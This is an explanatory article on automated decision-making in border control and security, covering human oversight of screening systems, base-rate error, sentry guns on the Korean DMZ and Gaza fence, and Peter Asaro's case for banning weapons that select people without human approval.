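# Fatal consequences of automated decisions in border control and security systems, and the "judge, jury and executioner" concern

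## What automated border and security decisions are, and what the "judge, jury and executioner" concern says

An automated decision in border control and security is a software output that determines what an authority does to a person, either directly or because officials seldom depart from it. Many of these decisions are trivial, such as opening an airport gate for a traveller. Others lead to a refused visa, detention, deportation or, where software controls a weapon, death. The software ranges from fixed rules that compare a name with a watchlist to machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) sorts the systems at the European Union's borders into four groups: biometric identity checks, risk assessment, border surveillance, and lie or emotion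 detectors, which were still on trial at the time of writing.

Critics of automated border and security systems often object that a machine should not be "judge, jury and executioner", a common idiom for someone who holds all the power over another person's fate. Whether the phrase fits a given system depends on which tasks the software performs and who can intervene.

### From sensor to consequence

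Border control and security work has six steps: detection, identification, classification, decision, enforcement and appeal. Software can perform any of them, though few systems perform all six.

Detection means noticing that someone is there. Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, does this with video surveillance from planes and drones. Identification means establishing who the person is. At an e-gate, the self-service barrier found in many airports, software checks that the passport is genuine, compares the traveller's face or fingerprints with the data on the passport's chip, and then checks that the traveller has permission to cross. If the biometric match fails, a border official takes over.

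Classification puts the person in a category. *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) describes PATRIOT, an American system that checked visa applicants against government databases. It returned a green light if it found no derogatory information and a red light, meaning a recommendation to refuse, if it found any. The next step is the decision, which changes the person's legal position. Automation at this step often assists the official. For example, Britain said it would give asylum caseworkers automated summaries of interviews and advice on particular countries, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

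The British Home Office has a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, that ranks deportation cases to help decide whom to take enforcement action against first. A speech in the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, cited the campaign group Privacy International's concern that officials may accept the tool's recommendations without proper scrutiny.

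On appeal, a judge or another official reviews the decision. Software rarely decides appeals, but researchers can use it to study the people who do. OpenGlobalRights' *Borders and AI* gives a researcher's account of using fine-tuned language models to read decisions on stays of removal, the orders that delay a deportation. Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 79.2%, a wide spread for a step that people rely on to catch earlier mistakes.

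An early mistake in this chain can harm the wrong person even when everyone afterwards follows the rules. Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches a traveller to someone on a watchlist. The classification that follows is correct for the person on the list, the officer applies the right rule to the wrong person, and the guards carry out a lawful order. Specialists measure how often such false matches occur with the false match rate, which CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, defines as the rate at which an algorithm wrongly indicates that two facial images come from the same person.

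### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act on a person until a human approves the action. PATRIOT had two humans in the loop, a Homeland Security Investigations officer who reviewed every output and a consular officer who then made the final decision. Remotely controlled armed drones also have a human in the loop. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that with drones a human still makes the decision to use lethal force, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

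A human *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. Robohub quotes a US Air Force planning document that expected people to move into this role, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Whether a supervisor can prevent a mistake depends mostly on how much time they have. Someone with ten minutes and a second camera may well catch it, but someone with two seconds has little chance of knowing when to stop the system.

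When a human is *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop the particular action. Autonomous weapons can work this way. Sharkey (2018) gives the US Defense Department's definition of them as weapons that, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This definition also covers weapons that need no approval but have a supervisor who can stop them.

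The clearest example so far comes from a battlefield. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that two years earlier ten autonomous drones came down on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." People still picked the field and launched the drones, but none of them looked at the particular soldiers before they died. Heyns (2017) says that humans remain in the "wider decision-making loop" of such systems while a computer determines whom to strike and when.

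### Advice that settles the matter

Border agencies mostly say that their systems only advise human decision-makers. Chatham House's *Meaningful human control* cites Australian officials who promise that a human makes the final determination, and British officials who have testified that risk profiling in immigration keeps a human in the loop. The distinction matters legally because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally bars authorities from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects "solely" by automated means. Exceptions apply where a contract requires such a decision, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

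An automated tool can heavily influence a decision that is still permitted because it is not "solely" automated. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) opens with the Home Office's "visa streaming" tool, which ran from 2015 to 2020 and sorted applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality. Officers then gave the riskier files more scrutiny. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office answered that it used the tool only to allocate applications, never to decide them. That answer was accurate but incomplete, because an applicant whose nationality raised the score met a more suspicious officer and never learned why.

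The developers of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial of automated lie detection for travellers, similarly promised that a guard would always take part in a refusal. Evelien Brouwer, a migration law researcher, doubted this, telling Amnesty International (2019) that the risk of decisions simply following the software was too high because there were many travellers, too few trained staff and political pressure for restriction. Brouwer added that a traveller or a court would struggle to tell afterwards whether a refusal had been automated. In the United States, immigration agents can apparently treat a face match as definitive even against contrary evidence, according to a coalition letter quoted by EFF, a digital rights group.

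A system can formally have a human in the loop and still produce automated decisions. A high rate of agreement does not prove this, since officials ought to agree with software that is nearly always right. It is more informative to look at what the reviewer is able to do. In a letter on solely automated decisions, the UK government says that whoever intervenes should be competent and have the authority to correct a wrongful outcome. That is a sensible minimum, but reviewers should ideally also have enough time and some evidence that did not come from the same system.

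### What the concern says

In a criminal case, police gather the evidence, a prosecutor decides whether to charge, a jury finds the facts, a judge applies the law, and other people carry out the sentence. This is slow, but it lets people at later stages catch earlier errors, and it gives the accused a chance to answer before being punished. The "judge, jury and executioner" concern is that a system which finds the facts, applies the rule and carries out the penalty removes these safeguards, so a mistake about the facts can lead to punishment without anyone checking it.

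People were already using this language when humans still controlled the machines in question. The title of a June 2015 article by A. Hudson, cited in *Drones, automated weapons, and private military contractors*, asked whether the US military and CIA should be "Judge, Jury, and Executioner". The article was about drone strikes, which humans ran. In 2022 San Francisco's police sought permission to use robots for deadly force. An officer would have controlled the robots, but the civil rights attorney Tifanei Moyer, in words reprinted by The Robot Report, objected to a debate over whether police may use them "to execute citizens without a trial, jury, or judge". City supervisors approved the policy at a first vote and then rejected it 8–3, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*.

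In both disputes, critics objected that one institution held too many powers at once. Software can combine those powers without anyone quite deciding to, and on a larger scale than any squad of officers could. The philosopher Peter Asaro bases a due process argument against autonomous weapons on this concern, which remains current. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, urges a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

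The best-documented analogue that did combine the functions is a welfare system. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) studied Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, and found that it combined automated inference, decision and action in one process. Recipients had to prove their innocence with documents about their income from years before. If they failed, the agency tried to recover the money.

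The separation of roles expected in a courtroom is already weak at borders. An officer at a port of entry may question a traveller, judge the answers and refuse entry within the hour. Ideas for Peace's *[De]Coded Discrimination* points out that border officials already have wide discretion, and that this discretion passes to the system when software replaces them. Sharma assigns courtroom-like roles to three American agencies: one acts as judge over visas and benefits, one as gatekeeper at the border, and one as police force inside the country. All three belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and under the vetting programme Sharma describes, they increasingly draw on the same pooled data. If officials at all three rely on the same wrong entry, their decisions are not independent checks. Sharma also notes that the rules excluding illegally obtained evidence do not apply in the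 removal hearings that may follow.

A fair objection to human checks is that they can also work against the person being assessed. Frankel (2026) describes American immigration officials who overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release people from detention, or altered the algorithm so that it recommended detention more often. A human who can reverse an output protects people only if they are trying to find out whether the output is right.

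### Errors when real targets are rare

Screening systems look for rare things, so their errors are worse than you would expect from their accuracy figures. A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it should have flagged but did not. The base rate is the share of people screened who really are what the system looks for.

Take 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. The software catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. It therefore flags 90 targets and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 people, which is about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,090 people flagged, 90 are real targets, or about 8%. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-flag rate *f*,

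share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, false flags far outnumber correct ones. Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct to only 9%. If 1 person in 100 were a target, about 90% of the same software's flags would be correct. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless one also knows how common targets are among the people the agency screens.

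In this example, a careful reviewer would clear 80% of the false flags and mistakenly clear 10% of the true ones, while a careless reviewer would clear 5% of all flags at random.

| | True flags left | False flags left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Careful reviewer | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| Random 5% rejected | about 86 | 950 | 8% |

The careful reviewer spares 800 innocent people and lets 9 more targets go, but seven in ten of the remaining flags are still wrong. The careless reviewer spares 50 people by luck, and the remaining flags are as likely to be wrong as before. An agency could still report the 5% rejection rate as proof of scrutiny. Review makes the remaining flags more accurate only if the reviewer rejects false flags more often than true ones, which requires information the software did not have. Automation bias, the tendency to accept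 a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it, makes this harder.

The extra information also has to be independent. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes the Hurricane Score, which the US immigration enforcement agency ICE uses to estimate how likely a person is to abscond. The score was based partly on how closely the agency already monitored the person, so tighter supervision raised the score, and a higher score could justify tighter supervision. A reviewer therefore could not treat the supervision level as independent confirmation of the score.

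On 16 November 2017, more than 50 experts in computing and related fields urged DHS to halt its Extreme Vetting Initiative (Common Dreams, 2017). ICE wanted software that would predict, among other things, which immigrants might commit crimes or terrorism. The experts raised the base-rate problem, writing that terrorist acts are so rare that even the most accurate possible model would produce a very large number of false positives (quoted in The Daily Beast). DHS dropped the request for machine learning in May 2018 without acknowledging the criticism, saying that the technology did not exist yet. It hired a contractor to supply about 180 human analysts instead.

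### What an appeal can repair

A false positive matters more when it cannot be undone, as when it leads to a death. An applicant wrongly refused a visa can still get it on appeal, though they lose months and perhaps a job offer. Release from detention does not give back the time. The Intercept (2020) reported on a lawsuit over ICE arrests in the New York area, where people stayed in jail until an immigration judge could see them. They had no access to the algorithm's classification of them, and most had no lawyer at that stage. A court that finds a deportation unlawful may order the person's return, but by then they may have lost their home and job, and also their safety if they were sent back to the place they fled.

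*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds that laws on solely automated decisions very often give people a right to request human intervention after the decision. That right is useful when a visa is refused, but it helps someone facing deportation only if the deportation is delayed until the review is finished, and it is meaningless once an automated gun has fired. A human therefore needs to be able to intervene earlier in the process when a decision is harder to reverse.

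Security agencies reasonably reply that false negatives can be irreversible too. An attacker whom the system misses may kill people, and the careful reviewer in the example let 9 real targets through. Whether the review is worth those misses depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a ten-minute interview, 1,000 false flags take up about 167 hours of innocent travellers' time, and many people would accept that to catch 90 attackers. If it leads to a shooting, the same false-flag rate puts 1,000 innocent people at risk of being shot, and 200 of them remain at risk even with the careful reviewer.

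## Sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

A sentry gun is a gun turret with cameras and software that detect people entering a strip of land. A false positive can quickly lead to a death because the machine that detects a person is also armed. SIPRI (2017), a survey of autonomous weapons by a peace research institute in Stockholm, found only three models: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. Both countries began developing sentry guns to guard their borders.

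### How the SGR-A1 deals with an intruder

A demilitarised zone (DMZ), about 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, separates South Korea from North Korea. Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun to help watch it. In 2006 the South Korean government expected to buy 1,000 of the guns at $200,000 each, according to Engadget's *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (2006).

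The gun first senses heat and movement. Velez-Green (2015) says in *The South Korean Sentry* that it can spot a target up to two miles away by day and one mile at night. Kumagai (2007) explains in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* that pattern-recognition software then separates humans from animals and other objects.

The next step is a spoken challenge. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes voice recognition and an access code, which would let a South Korean patrol identify itself. SIPRI writes that a human operator speaks to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment, while Velez-Green writes that the gun itself can issue warnings. The software can also reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender.

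If the intruder keeps coming, the gun raises an alarm at a command centre, where an operator can order it to fire a machine gun or a grenade launcher, according to Army Technology. The machine gun has a range of about 800 metres.

South Korea tested the gun at a guard post on the southern side of the DMZ in 2010. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several were reportedly in operation, but in 2017 SIPRI listed the model as retired. SIPRI adds that South Korea never fielded it inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there.

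### Who gives the order to fire

Sources disagree on whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a human command. Velez-Green cites reports that it can work with a human on the loop. One of the earliest pieces of evidence is a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team, that a human, not the robot, "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it. He also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin and a university report for the US Office of Naval Research.

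Samsung denied that the gun could fire on its own. The company said in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, likewise says in a photo caption that the gun fires if a human grants the command. SIPRI reports that the gun can only alert an operator, who then takes control, and that each gun needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

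Yoo's remark is weak evidence, since an engineer could say the same of a machine that always needs a human. Velez-Green admits that the matter is unsettled, but argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have acknowledged an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots. This is a reason to discount the denials, but it does not show that the mode existed. The SGR-A1 probably had a human in the loop when soldiers used it, but it is unclear whether it also had an unused automatic setting.

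DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II to carry out every step by itself, including questioning and warning the people it detected. Prospective buyers worried that the gun would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave it three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. According to SIPRI, DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen this mode, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly use the gun to guard air bases and other important sites.

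Buyers rejected the fully automatic version, which suggests that armies do not always adopt as much autonomy as vendors offer. But human approval in this gun is a setting that an owner could change in a crisis, and someone walking towards the gun would have no way of knowing.

### Treating everyone in the zone as an enemy

Sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, as SIPRI notes. Samsung's engineers avoided this problem by programming the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. The software then only has to detect people, which is much easier than determining whether they are attacking.

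The rule assumes that nearly everyone who appears in front of the gun is a real target. Velez-Green defends this assumption by arguing that the DMZ is heavily fortified and has no civilians in it, and that most North Korean refugees leave through China. Velez-Green would not apply it to the US-Mexico border, where the vast majority of people crossing illegally pose no military threat.

The assumption is not quite right even in Korea. Daeseong-dong, a South Korean farming village, lies inside the DMZ, and what holds for most refugees does not hold for all. StrategyPage (2010) reports that a South Korean fugitive had crossed the zone into North Korea the year before to seek asylum, while the last two North Korean incursions had happened four years earlier. When attacks are this rare, a handful of defectors, fugitives and lost farmers can make up a large share of the people a gun detects.

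A North Korean soldier who wants to defect looks just like an infiltrator until he surrenders, because he comes from the north, is probably armed and does not know the access code. A gun that recognizes raised arms could spare him, but only if he hears the challenge, understands it and can lift both arms. A wounded man or a woman carrying a child might not be able to. A human operator watching the video can see that a farmer is holding a hoe instead of a rifle, and can ask him what he is doing there.

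An operator who only supervises the gun has much less chance to prevent mistaken shootings. Velez-Green describes two ways to stop an SGR-A1 that is shooting at the wrong people: a remote signal and a switch on the gun. Velez-Green concedes that neither would probably save the first victims, because the operator could not foresee the mistake.

### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel deployed Sentry Tech along the Gaza fence in 2007, two years after it withdrew its settlers and troops from the territory. Soldiers call the system "Roeh-Yoreh", Hebrew for "Sees-Fires". Its machine guns are mounted on towers every few hundred metres, and soldiers control them from operations rooms. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* reported at the time of the deployment that, "for now", a human had to activate and fire each gun.

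*Remote-controlled killing* (Cook, 2010) describes how women soldiers aged 19 and 20 watched screens for anyone suspicious near the fence. If an officer authorised it, they aimed and fired the gun with a joystick, so two people had to agree before it killed anyone. The operator heard the shot through sensors on the tower.

Cook reports that the Israeli army admitted using Sentry Tech to kill at least two Palestinians in December 2009, several hundred metres inside the fence. The army refused to say how many people the system had killed in total, but Israeli media put the number at several dozen. That estimate is old and second-hand, and it does not show how many of the dead were armed.

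Whether human approval protected a farmer here depended on what the army told its soldiers to look for. In 2007 a senior Israeli official told Defense News that nobody had "any business approaching our border fence", which is close to the Korean presumption. Rotem Horowitz, who monitored the cameras for two years until the spring of 2023, described a stricter rule to PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, under which soldiers had to see a weapon and a threat before they could act. Horowitz said that when people approached the fence, soldiers usually fired near them to scare them away. The rules may have changed in between, or the official may have made them sound harsher than they were.

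The presumption is much harder to defend in Gaza than in Korea. More than 2 million people live in Gaza, and Cook describes a buffer zone that reached up to 300 metres into the territory and was unmarked, so someone could enter it without knowing. An officer who authorises fire at anyone inside such a zone adds little to the machine's output, because the officer is only checking the person's location, which the sensors have already established.

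The problem has become worse since the October 2025 ceasefire. Israel marks the edge of the area it holds with a "yellow line" of spaced concrete blocks, which the military has frequently moved deeper into Hamas-controlled territory, according to Arab News' *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazan civilians near armistice line*. OCHA's *Expansion of areas under Israeli control in Gaza endangers civilians* states that the UN verified 196 Palestinian deaths near Israeli-held areas between the ceasefire and early April 2026, many of them reportedly in places without clear markings. It does not say how many involved remote guns.

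Israel has also put machine guns on cranes at 23 sites in eastern Gaza. Soldiers operate some of the army's guns there remotely, according to *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026), a statement by the Palestinian human rights group PCHR. In June 2026, a shot from a crane-mounted gun hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent, according to UNICEF's *A child a day* (2026). UNICEF does not say whether the gun was remotely operated. Israel's military says its fire near the ceasefire line is meant to stop militant threats. That month, field commanders said the army had told troops near the line to use arrest procedures instead of lethal fire, but the military denied any change, according to Green Shaulov's *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line* (2026).

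No border gun is publicly known to have killed someone without a human approving the shot. Armies say little about these weapons, so an unreported case is possible. In the deaths that Israel has acknowledged, a soldier fired the gun. The best-known killings by autonomous weapons, such as those near Bakhmut, involved drones on a battlefield.

### How the fence failed on 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through the Gaza fence in about 30 places and began an attack that killed around 1,200 people. They started with what they call a "blinding plan" in their videos. They used drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications equipment and remote-controlled guns at the fence. Anyone could buy the drones online for as little as $6,500, while the fence had cost $1 billion, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Snipers shot at surveillance cameras and the guns' exposed ammunition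 boxes, the Middle East Institute reports.

At least one gun did work. Video shows a tower near Kissufim firing on a group of approaching fighters, according to PBS, which also verified attacks on at least two other towers. Dany Tirza, a former head of the army's fence administration, told PBS that the fence was meant to stop a few people from crossing and could not stop an army. The system also depended on a single control network, which Hamas cut.

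The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* explains that the army had relied so heavily on the guns and sensors that it kept few soldiers near the border, though it had also moved forces to the West Bank. Remote control also failed to keep the lookouts safe. Hamas overran the base at Nahal Oz, killed 15 of the women who worked there as lookouts and abducted seven more, according to Ynetnews' *IDF lookout post on Gaza border was left unguarded for 12 hours*.

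More autonomy would have helped only where both the gun and its cameras had survived, and Hamas attacked those too. Where they had survived, a gun that needed no operator could have kept firing after its communications failed, which one could take as an argument for more autonomy.

### Deterrence and escalation

The practical case for sentry guns is that they let an army guard a long border with fewer people. South Korea relies on conscripts and has a falling birth rate, and Israel wanted to keep its patrols away from ambushes and snipers. A Samsung spokesman quoted in Stilwell's *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ* also pointed out that human soldiers fall asleep and lose concentration. These benefits come mostly from automating surveillance, so an army can have them while leaving the shooting to a human.

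Velez-Green argues that letting the guns fire by themselves would make war less likely, because leaders start wars when they think they can win and a better defence deters them. Operators who have to approve every shot may be unable to cope with attacks at many points at once, and a sniper can escape before an operator approves the shot. A gun with a human "on the loop", who can stop it but doesn't have to approve each shot, avoids both problems. Delays matter in Korea because Seoul is only 35 miles south of the DMZ.

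The argument about simultaneous attacks looks more persuasive after 7 October, but a fixed light machine gun does not hold up an army for long. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* judged in 2007 that ordinary infantry weapons could easily destroy the SGR-A1, and that in a real war it would serve mainly as a "sacrificial tripwire". Velez-Green's account also contains a tension, because automatic fire will deter North Korea only if it believes the guns are capable of it, yet Velez-Green says South Korea could not admit to having such a mode.

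Opponents of autonomous weapons reply that these systems make it easier for governments to fight, and so make fighting more likely. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) raises this kind of concern about weapons that remove or reduce the human role. The concern applies less to a fixed gun than to a drone, because a government cannot use a fixed gun to invade another country. An SGR-A1 at the southern edge of the DMZ could not reach the military demarcation line in the middle of the zone, 2 kilometres away, so any North Korean soldier it hit would already have crossed that line.

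The greater danger with a fixed gun is an accident during a crisis. Suppose a North Korean patrol gets lost in fog and an automatic gun kills two of its soldiers. The North's commanders would not know whether Seoul ordered the shooting, and they may fire back before anyone can explain. A human operator might have held fire, particularly after an order to avoid provocation. South Korea could require human approval to fire whenever tensions rose, but the guns would then respond more slowly just when an attack was most likely.

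## The proposed ban on weapons that select people without human approval

Each government now decides whether a human must approve an armed machine's shots. Many states want a treaty that would require this approval, at least when the target is a person. Much of the moral case for such a treaty comes from Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that a machine should never have the authority to start using lethal force, however well it performs.

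### Asaro's argument

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro calls a weapon system autonomous if it carries out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. By this definition, an armed turret that picks its own targets is autonomous, but a drone that takes off and lands by itself is not if a pilot chooses the target and fires. Asaro leaves some systems with a human on the loop as borderline cases for negotiators to settle.

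One of the argument's three premises is that a lawful killing requires a considered judgment about the particular case. The laws of war forbid soldiers to attack civilians unless the civilians take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and has the purpose of helping one side in the conflict against the other. A villager who shoots at an armed robber does not meet the last condition, but a camera would only show a person firing a gun. Soldiers have to interpret the laws of war afresh in each situation, which Asaro contrasts with chess, a game computers play well because nobody has to interpret the rules.

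Asaro's argument also rests on due process, which he takes to mean that people can challenge both a rule and the decision to apply it to them. In court, people argue about whether a general rule fits the facts, and other people decide. A program can apply the rule, but in Asaro's view it cannot weigh conflicting interpretations as a judge does. He concludes that whenever a state rules on someone's rights, a human must make the final decision.

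The remaining premise is that the authority to use force can be delegated only to a person who can take responsibility. A general can delegate it to a colonel, and the colonel to a sergeant, but each superior keeps a duty to supervise. A machine cannot be responsible for anything, so nobody can delegate this authority to it. From these premises, Asaro derives a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use of force to be legitimate.

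A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon could argue that he has delegated nothing and is as responsible as someone who fires a missile. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that some lawyers think operators remain liable for whatever the weapon does. The commander's argument is convincing when he can predict what the weapon will attack, but much less so when it will select among people he has never seen.

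Supporters of a ban disagree about whether existing law already contains Asaro's duty. He thinks it is implicit in the laws of war, which assume throughout that those who follow them are human. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* instead presents human control as a new principle, needed to address a new threat. A treaty would mostly write down what the law already requires if Asaro is right, but if the ICRAC essay is right, a state that builds autonomous weapons today may be breaking no rule, and only a new treaty could stop it.

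### Borders, detention and the person at the screen

Asaro writes mainly about war, but he applies the same principle to border control, policing, crowd control and guarding prisoners. He adds that people might make similar arguments about automated arrest, detention and deportation, but he doesn't develop those arguments.

The argument for requiring human approval needs some adjustment for immigration decisions. A border force shoots people rarely enough for a human to consider every shot, but an immigration service decides far more cases. For these, a prompt hearing after an automated decision can sometimes replace human approval beforehand.

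Asaro also says that having a human in the process is necessary but not sufficient. The human needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. He imagines a poorly trained operator who verifies a stream of targets on a screen and presses a button to authorise each attack. Such an operator "may be no better than an automaton". Critics have since made the same complaint about the use of Lavender, Israeli software that listed suspected militants in Gaza. Asaro blames the designers too, because they created conditions in which nobody could decide responsibly. He rejects the defence that a rushed human does as badly as the machine, because he sees that as a reason to stop rushing the human.

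This half of the argument applies to more border systems than the ban would, because most border systems already involve a human in the decision.

### The tests for police force

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who called in 2013 for a global pause in building such robots, asked whether machines can select targets lawfully and whether they should select them at all. If they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, their killings are arbitrary and violate the right to life. Heyns thought that giving machines power over life and death might violate human dignity even if they could make that distinction. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a machine could not appreciate the value of the life it was taking, and adds that most humans have an innate resistance to killing.

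That resistance is an unreliable safeguard, since frightened or angry people do shoot. The dignity argument is harder to assess, because a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine decided to fire it. Dignity perhaps matters most to people who live near an automatic gun and know that nobody would consider their situation before it fired.

Under human rights law, police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. Human Rights Watch applied these tests to autonomous weapons in reports in 2014 and 2025. Force against a man climbing a border fence, for example, is unnecessary if he will stop when a guard shouts at him. It is not a last resort if nobody has tried to arrest him. Shooting him is disproportionate unless he threatens serious harm, and crossing a border without permission does not by itself endanger anyone's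 life.

Detecting a person at the fence does not establish that shooting them would be proportionate or necessary. Better software might recognise a weapon in the person's hands, which would help in judging proportionality, but someone would still have to try the alternatives to shooting. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, similarly warns that military autonomous weapons could spread to law enforcement and other security work, where using them against people would probably break human rights law.

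### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks autonomous weapons might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. As Asaro summarises the proposal, engineers would translate the laws of war and the commander's orders into programmed constraints, and an "ethical governor" would block any action that broke them. Because a robot can be sacrificed, it could also hold its fire when a soldier would shoot to stay alive. Even Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, said in 2011 that a robot could be programmed to behave "more ethically and far more cautiously" than a human, though he doubted anyone could make one reliable enough.

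Asaro answers that whether a machine ought to decide is a moral question, so no empirical evidence of how well it performs would be enough for him. He adds that remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear that leads them to shoot too soon. If software ever becomes better than people at telling civilians from combatants, he says, it can advise a human who makes the decision.

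The second reply is stronger than it may look. Suppose that over a year a border gun acting alone would fire correctly at 20 attackers and wrongly at 10 other people. An operator who can block any shot but cannot start one could not increase the number of wrongful shootings. A good operator might cut it to 2, and a useless one would leave it at 10. The machine's accuracy is therefore no reason to remove the operator if the aim is to protect innocent people. However, the operator could block or delay some of the 20 correct shots.

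There are two complications. Engineers might set the software to flag people more freely because they expect the operator to catch the errors. In many real systems, including Israel's guns on the Gaza fence, the operator can also fire at someone the software never flagged.

The dispute is thus mostly about situations in which a human has no time to approve a shot or has no radio link to the weapon. If approval is required, the weapon does not fire in those situations. Asaro would accept that even if a machine could save lives by acting alone, a position many people will find hard to defend in extreme cases. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whose criticism Asaro quotes, say that one either accepts a principle like this or does not.

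Asaro wrote in 2012 that machines would not match human performance "for some time to come". Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so this part of his argument is weaker, and his case now depends more on the moral principle.

### Combatants get no hearing

Due process is an odd thing to demand on a battlefield, because if it meant a hearing before death, human soldiers would violate it constantly. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or eating lunch, without anyone hearing the enemy's side first. Whether the shooting is lawful depends on whether the target is a combatant, and whether he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight.

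Asaro could instead require only that someone think about the lives an attack will take. But an artillery crew that shells a trench does not think about each soldier in it either. The crew chose the trench, much as the Ukrainian operators near Bakhmut chose the field where their drones came down. If the shelling is lawful, Asaro needs to explain why the drones are different.

Unlike a shell, which lands roughly where the crew aimed it, an autonomous drone selects its target after launch, when the situation may have changed. The ICRC (2026) argues in a position paper that obeying the law is especially difficult when people are the targets, because their legal protection can change rapidly before a strike. A man who was fighting a minute ago may now be wounded or surrendering. This is a better argument against autonomous weapons in battle than due process is, but it depends on what the machine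 can recognise, so Arkin could hope to answer it with better sensors.

Asaro's argument is stronger at a peacetime border, where the law does not divide people into combatants and civilians. Someone who crosses illegally keeps the ordinary legal protection against being shot. Whether force is lawful depends on what that person is doing, so an officer has to judge the individual case, as Asaro's first premise requires. A spoken warning also gives the person a limited hearing, because they can stop, answer or ask for asylum.

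People facing deportation have an even stronger claim to a hearing, but a mistaken deportation is usually less final than a death. Asaro's argument works best when applied to guns at a peacetime border, where the penalty is irreversible and people have a strong claim to be heard first.

Some borders, however, are also front lines. South Korea and Israel can argue that the laws of war apply at the DMZ and the Gaza fence, and those laws make shooting easier to justify. A ban that covered only police work would therefore not cover the borders where sentry guns are installed.

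### Killings by autonomous drones in Ukraine

News of the Bakhmut attack emerged in 2026, about two years after it happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a second case, in July 2026, in which a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The drone resembled a small model aeroplane and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Forensic analysis found no link to a human operator during the flight.

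Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander whose weapon unforeseeably kills someone after losing contact is unlikely to face prosecution. Loss of contact is common because jamming cuts the link to the operator, and investigators may be unable to establish later what the drone's sensors detected.

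The accountability gap is real but limited. Investigators can still ask whether a petrol station was a lawful target, and whether it was reckless to send an experimental drone to a place where civilians were sheltering. Both questions concern decisions people made before launch. But nobody was in a position to notice the civilians and call off the attack.

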